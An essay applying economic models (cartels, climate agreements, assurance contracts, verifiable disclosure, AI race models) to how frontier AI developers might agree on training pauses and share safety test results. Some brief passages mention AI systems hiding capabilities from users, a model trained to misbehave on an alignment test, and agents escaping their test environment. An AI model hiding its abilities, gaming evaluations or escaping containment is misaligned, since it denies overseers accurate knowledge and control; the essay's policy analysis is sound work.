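Cramton and Palfrey work out what happens when a refusal changes the others' beliefs, using two firms considering a cartel. Each firm's unit cost is between 0 and 1, and only that firm knows it. Under the proposed deal, the firm with the lower cost supplies the whole market at the monopoly level, and the two share the revenue in a way that rewards honest cost reports. If either refuses, they compete, and each chooses its output based on what it believes about the other.

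If a refusal revealed nothing about the refuser's costs, both firms would sign, whatever their own costs. Even a firm with a cost of about 0.22, which gains the least from the cartel, expects a profit of 0.0999 from it, compared with 0.093 from competing. But low-cost firms have the least to gain, so the other firm will take a refusal as a sign of low costs. It will then expect the refuser to produce a lot and cut its own output, which makes competing more profitable for the refuser.

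Cramton and Palfrey look for a group of types that would gain by refusing if the rival believed that exactly this group refuses, while all other types would still rather sign. Here the group is every firm with a cost below 0.444. The cartel looked voluntary on the usual test, but it fails this one because refusing changes the rival's belief in a way that improves the refuser's position.

In the other main example, the effect is the opposite. The two firms consider a rule that neither may produce less than a small minimum amount. High-cost firms dislike it, since they would rather produce very little than either meet the minimum or close. But a firm that refuses reveals that its costs are high, and its rival responds by producing more, which makes refusing unattractive. Firms of every type therefore accept the rule, including some that would have rejected it if refusing revealed nothing.

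Refusing a pause hints that a developer's costs are high, and whether the developer gains from refusing depends on how its rivals react to that hint. If they give up on the current generation of models and spend their money elsewhere, it gains, as the low-cost firm does in the cartel example. If they race harder, it loses. A rival seems more likely to give up if it is far behind and to race harder if it is close. If so, evenly matched developers have less to gain from refusing than the usual participation condition implies, and a clear leader has more.

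### The closest worked-out case is climate policy

Countries negotiating over emissions have the same two temptations as developers: to exaggerate the cost of doing their share, and to stay out and enjoy what the others do. Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, treat both at once. In their model, there are so many countries that none affects the total alone. A country that makes an effort e to cut emissions ends up with

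U = t + α · e + (1 − α) · E − e² / (2θ)

where t is the money it receives and E is the worldwide effort. The share α of the benefit from its own effort stays at home, and the rest goes to everyone. The last term is the cost, which is lower for a country with a higher efficiency θ. Others can observe the effort but not θ, and the payments among the countries must balance.

A country acting alone sets effort e = αθ, because it ignores what its effort does for the others. The best outcome for the world is e = θ. Martimort and Sand-Zantman mostly assume that if any country refuses to join, every country goes back to acting alone. Under that assumption, when private information prevents the best outcome, the best voluntary agreement sets efforts between these two levels. The countries for which cutting emissions is hardest pay into a "green fund", which subsidizes those that cut more. Some of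 the least efficient countries make no more effort than they would have made alone, and they contribute as much as they expect to gain from the efforts of the rest, so they are indifferent about joining. They would leave if they had to contribute more, but lowering their contribution would make efficient countries more tempted to pose as inefficient ones.

In Martimort and Sand-Zantman's simulations, a two-option menu achieves most of the gains of the best voluntary agreement. A country can either pay a fixed contribution, or pay a different contribution and receive a subsidy for each unit of effort.

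In this model, countries can lose surprisingly little to private information. Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. If α is at most one third, the conditions above imply that a self-financed and voluntary agreement can reach the full optimum. If α is one half, private information eliminates about 5 percent of what countries could gain by cooperating. Under Mailath and Postlewaite's limit, the same number of parties deciding jointly on a single yes or no would gain nothing. The results differ because each country can choose its own effort. A country that exaggerates its cost is certain to get a smaller subsidy, however many others there are, whereas a developer that exaggerates in a joint vote only risks changing the decision.

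Developers could copy this by agreeing on a pace instead of a collective stop. Each could either pay a fixed sum and train at full speed, or slow down and collect money for every week of delay. This would suit developers whose costs differ a lot, and because all of them would choose from the same menu, they wouldn't have to agree on who is ahead.

The parallel fails in one important respect. In the climate model, only total effort counts, and a country that does nothing takes nothing away from those that do more. But a developer that buys its way out of slowing down gains a lead over those that slow down, and it may be enough on its own to keep much of the danger in place. The menu therefore fits risks that add up across companies, such as accidents with deployed models, better than the risk that the most advanced developer builds something uncontrollable. Two smaller differences also weaken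 the parallel. Rivals can't easily see how much research a developer does during a slowdown, whereas countries can measure each other's emissions fairly well. Developers also disagree about how dangerous their models are, while all countries in the climate model agree on the value of a cleaner atmosphere.

The results also depend on what happens to a country that refuses. If the others carry on without it and impose no punishment, Martimort and Sand-Zantman find that no agreement does better than business as usual. If the others can punish it as severely as possible, they can reach the full optimum, but only with threats that nobody would want to carry out. *Accords environnementaux* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2014) likewise shows that the condition for reaching the optimum changes with the arrangement that applies when talks fail. An agreement among developers would have one advantage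 here, because with only three or four signatories, one refusal can really bring the whole deal down.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Hassabis's answer at Davos was an informal pledge of this kind. The formal version is an assurance contract, which requires signers to contribute only if enough others sign. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike before a flood. If the mayor starts building only when everyone has agreed to help, residents don't risk wasting their work and can't leave the job to their neighbors.

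Everyone signing is then a stable outcome, but so is nobody signing, because a developer that expects even one other to stay out has no reason to sign. Developers that all want a pause could therefore fail to agree on one, each waiting for the others to sign first.

Tabarrok's remedy, the *dominant assurance contract*, adds a refund bonus, which an entrepreneur promises to pay to everyone who signed if too few people sign. If the project is worth more to each person than the price and the contract requires all of them to sign, each does best by signing, whatever the others do, because a signatory gets either the project or the bonus. All of them therefore sign, and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. This would suit developers that are all known to want the pause but don't trust each other to sign. The entrepreneur would need enough money to make the promise credible but wouldn't expect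 to spend it.

The bonus is less attractive when some developers may not want the pause. In the three-developer example, a pause that requires all three signatures happens 12.5 percent of the time without a bonus. If an outsider promises each signatory half a billion dollars should the deal fail, developers with costs up to about 7 billion sign, including some that would lose from a pause and are hoping to collect the bonus. The pause then happens nearly 20 percent of the time, but the outsider pays 0.58 billion on average. The developers can't fund the bonus themselves, because those that refuse to sign won't contribute and those that sign would only be paying each other.

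Tabarrok's own calculation with private values shows a similar weakness. He assumes a large group in which each person's value for the project is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a project that costs nothing to produce. A profit-maximizing entrepreneur then requires about half the group to sign, and the contract fails half the time, even though the project is always worth having. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* makes the related objection that these contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

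Refund bonuses have worked well in laboratory experiments. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, found that bonuses paid only to early contributors increased early contributions and made fundraising more successful. An experiment summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) is closer to the problem of an AI developer that stays out, because several owners had to agree to sell before a project could go ahead, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and projects reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often.

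Conditional pledges can also work without a bonus or a fixed number of signatures. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each participant pledges to contribute if at least k participants do, and chooses its own k. The rule then picks the largest group whose conditions are all met. If two developers ask for three participants and the third asks for two, all three pause. If one of the first two refuses to pause whatever the others do, nobody pauses. A participant can avoid any risk by choosing a k high enough that it would be happy to contribute as one of k participants.

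*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports an experiment with 195 people in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every member had 10 points to keep or contribute. Each contribution gave each of the five members 6 points, so the contributor lost 4 points while the group received 30. Some groups used conditional pledges, while members of the others chose only whether to contribute. In the last ten rounds, contribution rates averaged 93 percent with conditional pledges and 60 percent without.

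In a second version, each person had a 20 percent chance of getting no benefit from contributions and knew only whether they themselves would benefit. This is the better comparison for developers, since any of them might secretly prefer to race. Among those who did benefit, contribution rates were 81 and 53 percent. About three quarters of the outcomes with conditional pledges were efficient, meaning nobody could have done better without someone else doing worse, but cooperation often broke down in the final rounds.

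In the early rounds of the first version, groups with and without the pledges contributed about equally. The groups with pledges contributed more only after people had seen how the others behaved. Frontier developers might face one such decision per generation of models, so they would have few chances to learn. Reischmann also cites a 1988 experiment by Banks and others in which requiring unanimity seemed to lower contributions. That counts against requiring every developer to sign when a slightly smaller group would be enough.

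### Companies that were never going to sign

Some developers will probably stay out of any deal the leading American companies could write. Chinese labs answer to a different government, and some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and modify them. A clause that voids the deal unless these developers sign would give them a veto. If the deal leaves them out, they will go on training, which makes the pause worth less to the signatories.

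Outsiders can greatly reduce the value of a pause. Suppose they cut each signatory's gain from 6 billion to 4 billion, because some of the danger remains and the outsiders catch up. With three signatories, a pause is then worth having one sixth of the time instead of half, and the average joint gain from efficient pausing falls from 2.44 billion to 0.5 billion. Cutting each company's gain by a third therefore removes about four fifths of the deal's value. This is consistent with Amodei's remark about chips. If export controls keep Chinese labs well behind, the companies' own pause is worth more to them, and private information about their costs does less damage.

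A pause doesn't help every outsider equally. One with its own ideas and enough chips catches up week by week, whereas one that mostly learns from the leaders' published work and released models may slow down when they do. The signatories are likely to disagree about which kind they face, and a developer that wants to keep racing has a reason to describe the outsiders as fast. They could instead agree that the pause lapses if an outside model passes a specified set of tests. This conditional pledge depends on a measurement, so no outsider has to sign anything. It also limits how much each signatory can lose, which should make signing easier for a developer with high costs. The signatories could run the tests themselves on models from a Chinese lab that publishes its weights, but if a lab keeps its models private, they would have to wait for a release, and by then it may have trained something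 better.

Open-weight developers are also harder to pay off. The signatories can stop paying a company that resumes training, but a published model stays available after the payments end, so one release can undo the benefit of earlier payments. Paying one such company not to publish also gives others a reason to announce plans to publish. The signatories could reasonably pay a few known companies with large clusters, but not everyone who might train on a smaller scale. For those smaller developers, the useful question is how long a pause can last before their progress makes it pointless.

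## Can proof of progress take the place of payments?

The theorems on payments assume that a developer can claim any cost it likes. If it must instead support its claims with evidence that it can hide but not fake, it can understate its progress but not overstate it.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies rules for parties that can hide their capabilities but not fake them. The paper is about AI agents whose abilities and aims are unknown to the people using them, but the logic of its general result doesn't depend on the parties being AI agents. A version of the revelation principle still holds, but the rule that keeps everyone honest has to deter only the lies that a party could back up. For a developer, those are claims to be less advanced than it is.

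### Which constraints disappear

In the running example, costs lie between 0 and 12 billion dollars. Suppose a developer's cost depends only on its progress, and an auditor can verify any progress the developer chooses to show. Then a developer with a cost of 3 billion can no longer convincingly claim that its cost is 4 billion.

Without evidence, a developer with the lower cost had to make at least two thirds of a billion more on average than one with the higher cost, or it would claim to have the higher cost. This requirement made the deal unaffordable, and evidence removes it.

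An equal split of the gain now works because developers prove their costs instead of just claiming them. A developer's average profit is 1.69 billion if its cost is 3 billion and 1.33 billion if its cost is 4 billion. The gap of about 0.35 billion was too small when costs were only claimed, but it no longer matters.

A developer can now lie only by hiding progress, and it never gains by doing so. Suppose a developer with a cost of 8 billion shows only enough to prove a cost of 6 billion. In any pause that would have happened anyway, it receives 1 billion less. It also causes pauses it should have avoided. If its rival has a cost of 5 billion, honest reports sum to 13 billion and both keep racing. With the false report they pause, and the developer loses 2 billion and receives only half a billion in payment. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. The developers pause training in exactly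 the right cases, the payments cancel out, and neither developer ends up worse off than if they had raced. Together they get the whole 2 billion without a subsidy.

Proof of progress replaces the outside money, but the developers still have to compensate each other. If their costs are 3 billion and 8 billion, the developer with the lower cost still pays the other 2.5 billion.

Evidence can also help when a developer's progress and danger reading are both private. In the earlier example, a developer with progress of 4 and danger of 1 had the same stake in a pause as one with progress of 6 and danger of 3, so no formula could separate them. If developers have to prove both figures, the one with the lower figures can't pass for the other. The one with the higher figures could hide some of its results, but revealing them all brings about a pause that benefits it even after it compensates its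 rival. This works only for dangers that a developer can't fake. A company could train a model to misbehave on an alignment test, but it couldn't make the model break into systems beyond the model's ability.

The weakest assumption here is that progress determines how much a developer loses by joining the agreement. A test can prove what a model can do, but not how impatient the company's investors are or how much risk its board sees. Paying for proven progress also gives a developer that knows the audit date a reason to train faster until then.

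The proof can be rough. Suppose an auditor can establish only whether each developer's cost is above or below 6 billion. If both costs are below, the developers pause without payments. If both are above, they race. If one is above and the other below, the low-cost developer offers the other a fixed 3 billion, and each then votes on the pause. This rule captures 94 percent of the possible gain, compared with 84 percent under the best self-financed rule without evidence and 75 percent under a plain vote. If the auditor can place each cost in a band 2 billion wide, a similar rule captures more than 99 percent.

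### Why a developer might volunteer its evidence

Developers may show their evidence even if no rule requires it. Grossman and Milgrom each published the argument for this in 1981, and economists call it *unravelling*. Suppose the pause is settled, and the first developer will pay half a billion to the second for every billion of cost it believes the second has. If the second developer shows nothing, the first might assume an average cost of 6 billion. But then every developer with a cost above 6 billion would rather prove it. The first developer would now take silence to mean a cost between 0 and 6 billion, or 3 billion on average, so developers with costs above 3 billion would prove theirs too. The same reasoning lowers the estimate to 1.5 billion and then further, until the first developer takes silence to mean a cost of zero.

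This works for a developer that wants to look advanced, as one seeking compensation does. A developer that fears inspection, or expects rivals to respond to its lead by racing harder, wants to look as if it is behind. The least advanced developer would then have the most reason to come forward, but it can't prove that it isn't hiding a stronger model on another cluster. No one starts the chain of disclosures, so staying silent reveals little about a developer's progress. Terms that pay for progress therefore tend to encourage disclosure, while terms that burden the leader, such as stricter inspections or a longer pause, encourage hiding. A real developer may face both incentives, because the evidence that earns it compensation from rivals can also attract a regulator's attention.

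Even a developer that wants to look advanced may keep quiet. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews several reasons. One is that rivals may not know whether it has any proof to give. If one developer in ten can't prove its cost of pausing because no suitable test is ready, rivals will estimate a silent developer's cost at about 2.9 billion, and any developer with a lower cost can stay silent and be taken for one without proof. Disclosure may also be costly. If proving its position costs a developer half a billion in leaked methods and lost time, it will stay silent whenever its cost of pausing is below 2 billion.

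A more serious obstacle is that rivals may exploit what they learn. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over some territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a weak or a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers less than a strong country would accept, and a strong country fights. A strong country could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would then gain from a sneak attack, which is otherwise too risky because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, and they go to war. For an AI developer, the weak point could be a training method that an evaluator would notice while measuring the model's capabilities.

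Proof can also weaken a developer's bargaining position. Suppose the first developer has a cost of zero, the second has a cost of 8 billion, and the first makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the second proves its exact cost, the first offers 2 billion, which just covers the second's loss, and keeps the joint gain of 4 billion. If the second proves only that its cost is at least 6 billion, the first does best by offering 3 billion, and the second gains 1 billion. If the second proves nothing, the first offers nothing and there is no pause.

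*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes parties in this position, who would rather the other side know only part of their private information than all of it. They can do about as well by choosing freely what to show as by committing to a disclosure policy in advance, but some equilibria leave them worse off than if they had no evidence to show. Developers can avoid much of this risk by agreeing on the payment formula before anyone proves anything. The equal split protects a developer with a cost of 8 billion in this way, because it fixes that developer's share of the gain whatever the auditor finds.

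### Showing only to those who reciprocate

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. In their *commitment games*, each party learns its type and then submits a device, a binding rule that determines what the party does and to whom it reveals its type. The device can make both depend on the devices the others submit. A developer's device might commit it to open its records to any rival whose device does the same and also commits that rival to the agreed rule for pausing. If a rival submits any other device, the developer reveals nothing to that rival and takes whatever action hurts the rival most.

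The result is a folk theorem, meaning that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. If the parties can verifiably disclose their types, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each party, knowing its own type, expects at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. Many efficient outcomes meet this condition, including some that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out. Forges (2013) had proved an earlier theorem for parties that could make conditional commitments but not prove their types, so its outcomes still had to be incentive compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that requirement because each party's type is verified by the others, who then act on it. Their devices also prevent the war in the example, since the strong country can open its gates only to a rival that has bound itself not to attack the weak point.

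"At least as much as under punishment" is a weaker condition than voluntary participation in the running example, which requires that a developer do at least as well as by racing. The equal split meets both conditions. But the theorem also allows deals that a developer accepts only because refusing would leave it worse off than an ordinary race would, and companies would be unlikely to call those deals voluntary.

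The theorem assumes strong commitment power. Each party must see the others' rules and be sure nobody can change them later. The rules must cover actions as well as disclosure, including a punishment that the punisher might not want to carry out when the time comes. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack these abilities, and they present the result as an ideal for parties without a trusted third party.

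They also show how computer programs could act as the devices. The simplest version cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it would reject a partner whose program did the same thing with different code. Their program instead checks how the other programs would behave toward it. Because those programs are also checking it, the checking could go on forever, so each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking. A cheat can exploit this slightly. If the chance is 1 percent, the cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

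*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require parties to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton anticipate part of this problem, which is that a rival reading the code might find the private information in it. They suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices decide. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything another agent's device had refused to disclose. Two companies could approximate the conditional commitments with ordinary contracts, but a court or someone else would still have to enforce them.

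### When knowing the rival's position makes things worse

If developers disclose their progress and then fail to agree, they go back to racing with better information about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how such information affects the risk of disaster. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

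If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader always wins, and it takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, a more capable team takes more care because it is more confident of winning. With two teams, its safety level is its capability divided by 1 + e, again up to 1. For two teams, these formulas give the following risks of disaster.

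| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, but frontier developers already know too much for that. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, making every team's capability public lowers risk when µ and e are both low, and raises it when µ is high, meaning that capability varies widely. With private knowledge, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. With public knowledge, the risk comes from close races. As µ grows, both situations become less likely, but the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance of a close race.

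In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The chance that the first competitor wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−m · d))

where d is its lead in capability minus safety, e is here the base of natural logarithms, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is low, a small lead hardly matters, so cutting corners gains little. If m is very high, the smallest lead decides everything.

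They find that openness is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness becomes riskier at m = 6. On a scale where dropping all precautions is worth 1, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 then wins about 65 percent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time. At lower values of m, competitors that learn they are far apart compete less, which reduces the danger by more than learning they are close increases it.

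Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Soviet leadership never backed this up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The unravelling argument suggests that the Americans should have taken the lack of proof as a sign of weakness, but they had little reason to, because the Soviet government kept nearly everything secret. Sputnik, also launched in 1957, did prove that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the space race began. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that know they are far behind mostly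 don't try to catch up. Four cases chosen to illustrate a model are weak evidence for it, but they show that both effects are plausible.

Frontier AI may well be decisive enough to make disclosing progress dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers are confident of rapid progress, and both conditions seem to hold for the leading models. If the top companies are also at similar stages, publishing their exact progress without a deal could lead them to race more recklessly.

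But neither model lets the competitors sign an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that to later work, noting that with an agreement, information could help by letting each side's behavior depend on the other's. The danger arises between disclosure and agreement. Developers can shorten that period by committing to the rule before they reveal anything, or avoid most of the danger by revealing their positions to someone other than their rivals.

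### Who keeps the reports

An auditor could collect each developer's evidence, apply the agreed rule, and announce only whether they should all pause. The companies would have to trust the auditor to test models competently, apply the rule honestly, and keep what it learns secret, even after its staff leave. Unlike the guarantor described earlier, an auditor puts up no money, so it has no stake in the decision as long as its fee doesn't depend on the outcome. If the developers are paying for proven progress, the auditor doesn't need to search for hidden models before the decision, because hiding them only costs a developer money. Once a pause begins, developers can gain from hiding models, so checking for breaches is a separate task that does require searching for them.

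Secure multi-party computation can do part of this work without an auditor. These cryptographic methods let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to anyone. Developers would enter their costs in encrypted form and learn only the result. They would still have to trust the software and the computers it runs on, and some versions also assume that not too many participants collude. But the calculation can't verify that the inputs are true. Without proof, a developer would inflate its cost as readily as it would when reporting it to a rival, and the false figure would stay hidden by the encryption.

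A combination looks more promising. Independent evaluators could test each company's models and sign the results, and the secure computation would accept only signed results. Each evaluator would know one company's position but not its rivals', so a single leak would do less damage. The embedded evaluators that some developers pledged to admit in 2026 could perhaps do this testing. The companies would still have to agree on how to convert test results into costs, because no cryptographic method can determine that conversion.

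Whatever method the developers use, the result reveals something about their costs. A developer with a cost of 8 billion that hears "pause" knows that its rival's cost is at most 4 billion. The payments reveal more. Under the equal split, a developer with a cost of 3 billion that has to pay 2.5 billion can work out that its rival's cost is exactly 8 billion. Rough evidence reveals less, because the fixed payment of 3 billion shows only which half of the range the rival's cost is in, and the vote adds a little more. With three developers and an equal split, each learns the sum of the other two costs but not the individual amounts.

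A "no" can also cause problems. The developer with a cost of 8 billion now knows that its rival's cost is between 4 and 12 billion, so on average the rival is level with it. Before the talks, it would have expected to be ahead. It may respond by cutting corners, as developers do in the models of close races. If it can ask again, it could learn much more by withholding some of its evidence and entering a cost of 6 billion. If the answer changes to "pause", it knows that its rival's cost is between 4 and 6 billion. The contract should therefore fix the evidence in advance, allow only one question per round, and make the answer binding.

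## Can rivals be brought to share their safety test results honestly?

In an exchange of safety data, unlike a pause, developers trade the information itself. They can all use it at once, but it may reveal how capable the supplier's models are. A supplier can also withhold part of it without being noticed, because the others can't tell a developer that ran ten tests and shared nine reports from one that ran only nine.

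Decades ago, economists began studying a similar problem in which companies race for the same patent and each could help the others by sharing what it has learned so far.

### Selling knowledge to a rival

*Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge* (d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet, 2000) analyzes two companies trying to make the same invention. The first to succeed gets a patent worth 1, and the other gets nothing. A company's knowledge determines its *invention rate*. At a rate of 0.6 a year, for example, it has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in any given month. The leader's rate is λ, which only the leader knows. The follower's rate is μ, which both know and which is no higher than λ. Both discount future money at the rate δ. If they share nothing, their expected payoffs are

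leader: λ / (λ + μ + δ), follower: μ / (λ + μ + δ).

The leader can disclose some or all of its knowledge. If it discloses an amount D, between μ and λ, the follower's rate rises to D. The leader can't disclose more than it has, because the follower would find out by trying the knowledge on test samples. In return, the follower pays the leader a share f(D) of the prize, but only if the follower wins the race. By then the follower has the money, and a court can more easily verify what it received. The payoffs become

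leader: (λ + D · f(D)) / (λ + D + δ), follower: D · (1 − f(D)) / (λ + D + δ).

The fee only moves money from one company to the other, so together they get (λ + D) / (λ + D + δ). This sum rises with D because a higher D brings the invention sooner, so full disclosure is best for the pair.

Suppose the leader's rate is 0.6, the follower's is 0.2, and the discount rate is 0.1. Without sharing, the leader expects 0.667 and the follower 0.222. If the leader discloses everything, each expects 0.462 before the fee, and the total rises from 0.889 to 0.923. The leader needs a fee of at least 0.444 of the prize to offset its lost advantage, and the follower can afford up to 0.519. Any fee in between leaves both better off.

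The follower doesn't know the leader's rate, so the contract has to name a fee for every amount the leader might disclose. D'Aspremont and colleagues find a whole family of suitable schedules. At one end is

f₀(D) = (D − μ) / (D + μ + δ),

which leaves a leader that discloses everything exactly as well off as if it had shared nothing. At the other end,

f₁(D) = f₀(D) · (D + δ) / D

gives the leader the entire gain. Any schedule that divides the gain between these extremes in a fixed proportion also works, in the sense that a leader with any rate does best by disclosing all it knows. The table shows what the leader in the worked case expects under each. The last column is for a flat fee, which the follower pays whoever wins, set so that a fully open leader again just breaks even.

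| Rate the leader discloses | Fee f₀, if the follower wins | Fee f₁, if the follower wins | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (nothing new) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.671 |
| 0.4 | 0.649 | 0.675 | 0.672 |
| 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.670 |
| 0.6 (everything) | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.667 |

Under f₀, the leader loses by disclosing only part of what it knows and is indifferent between disclosing everything and nothing. If it gets any larger share of the gain, full disclosure is its best choice. Each further disclosure raises both the fee and the chance that the follower wins and has to pay it, so the last pieces of knowledge earn the leader the most. A flat fee lacks this second effect, and under it the leader does best by withholding about a third of its rate. D'Aspremont and colleagues warn that flat fees can leave disclosure incomplete when the leader is far enough ahead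 that λ exceeds μ + δ, as it does here.

The schedules would not deter a leader that could exaggerate its knowledge. If a leader with a rate of 0.4 could pass its knowledge off as worth 0.6 under f₀, its payoff would rise from 0.571 to 0.642. The contract works only because this knowledge is hard evidence, which a leader cannot exaggerate.

With that one restriction on lying, the two companies can achieve what Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out for an ordinary sale. The leader discloses fully, the payments balance, and neither company regrets signing once it knows the other's position. The follower's ignorance doesn't weaken its bargaining position. Whichever company makes the offers keeps the whole gain, and the follower can secure it by proposing f₀, which the leader accepts at once.

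The result is less secure with more than two companies. A leader facing several followers may want to sell to only one, but it can't credibly promise to exclude the rest if a court can check what the leader transferred only after a buyer has won. Companies that need investors have another reason to disclose. D'Aspremont and colleagues compare their model with Bhattacharya and Ritter's 1983 model, in which a company reveals knowledge to get a better price for its shares and its rivals learn it too. Companies that know more reveal more, but they always keep some of it back. Frontier developers raise a great deal of money from investors, so this kind of partial disclosure may account for much of what they publish about their models.

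### When several developers have something to add

With more than two companies, the contract also has to specify which one is the leader. *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, 1991; journal version 1992) gives that role to whichever company discloses the most. Each company then chooses how much effort to put into development, which the others can't observe. A follower that succeeds pays the leader a license fee out of its profits, and each follower may also have to pay an entry fee before it starts. If the leader can charge entry fees and limit the number of followers, the companies share all their knowledge and each puts in the efficient amount of effort.

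License fees alone are sometimes enough to secure full disclosure. With N companies, the fees work if each company would have at least a 1/N chance of success even at the lowest level of knowledge (20 percent for five companies). Fees can fail when superior knowledge is rare and valuable, because a company that knows far more than the rest can disclose slightly more than the others, collect the leader's fees, and keep the best of its knowledge for itself. AI developers would face this problem if, say, one of them had found a much better way to detect deception in its models while the others had made only ordinary progress.

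License fees can also produce too much sharing. The leader earns the most when several followers succeed, although a second success adds nothing to the value of the invention. Bhattacharya and colleagues construct a case in which the leader discloses everything even though society would be better off if it disclosed less.

In their model, only the best company's knowledge matters once everyone has shared. But AI developers run different tests and find different flaws, so their data probably add up. *Knowledge as a public good* (d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet, 1998) models knowledge that adds up in this way. Each of n companies reports how much it knows, and can understate this but not overstate it. Everyone's development costs fall as the pooled knowledge grows, and each company then privately chooses how much effort to make. A contract divides the prize according to what each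 company reported and which of them succeeded.

If a company's beliefs about the others don't depend on its own knowledge, some contract of this kind achieves full disclosure and efficient effort, with payments that always balance. But in general the companies are sure to find it worth signing only before they have acquired that knowledge, a limitation the expected-externality mechanism shares. If only the best company's knowledge counts, every company is still willing to take part after all the knowledge has been disclosed. The proof shows that a suitable contract exists, but d'Aspremont and colleagues leave its construction as an open problem.

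The timing is easier for AI developers to get right here than in a deal over a pause, because they can agree now to share the results of tests on models they haven't trained yet. The condition on beliefs is harder to meet. A developer that finds a new danger in its own model has reason to expect the same danger in similar models, so what it believes about its rivals depends on what it knows about its own model. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees a contract, though one may still be possible.

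### When the knowledge is about danger

In all these models, sharing is valuable because it brings the invention sooner or makes it cheaper. Safety data should instead lower a risk that everyone faces, and it may be a drawback if they also speed up development. To extend the worked case, suppose the leader's system is safe, but the follower's has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if the follower wins. In a disaster, the follower loses its prize and the leader loses as much as the prize is worth. The leader's safety data would reduce the chance of disaster to 12 percent. The table shows how the payoffs before any fee depend on how much the data also speed up the follower.

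| Effect of the leader's data | Leader | Follower | Together | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shared | 0.622 | 0.178 | 0.800 | 5% |
| Make the follower safer, no faster | 0.640 | 0.196 | 0.836 | 3% |
| Also raise its rate from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.564 | 0.264 | 0.828 | 4% |
| Also raise its rate from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.812 | 6% |

If safety data don't speed up the follower, the leader gains by sharing them, so it needs no fee and has no reason to hold anything back. Accident reports are the most likely example. A rival that read how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 could fix its own test environment without learning much about how to train a stronger model.

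If the data help the follower moderately, the leader loses 0.058 by sharing them and the follower gains 0.086. Fee schedules are meant for this situation. The public also benefits, because the chance of disaster falls from 5 to 4 percent.

The last row is more troubling because sharing raises the chance of disaster to 6 percent. The data makes the follower safer, but the follower also wins half the time instead of a quarter, which outweighs the improvement in its safety. The average wait for the invention falls from 15 months to 10. The companies are still jointly better off, so with a suitable fee they would share the data. A contract that makes both companies share honestly can therefore make everyone else less safe. Sharing methods for making models follow instructions more reliably may have this effect, because these methods also make the models more useful. The developers' willingness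 to sign is not evidence that an exchange reduces risk, so someone has to judge separately what each type of data does.

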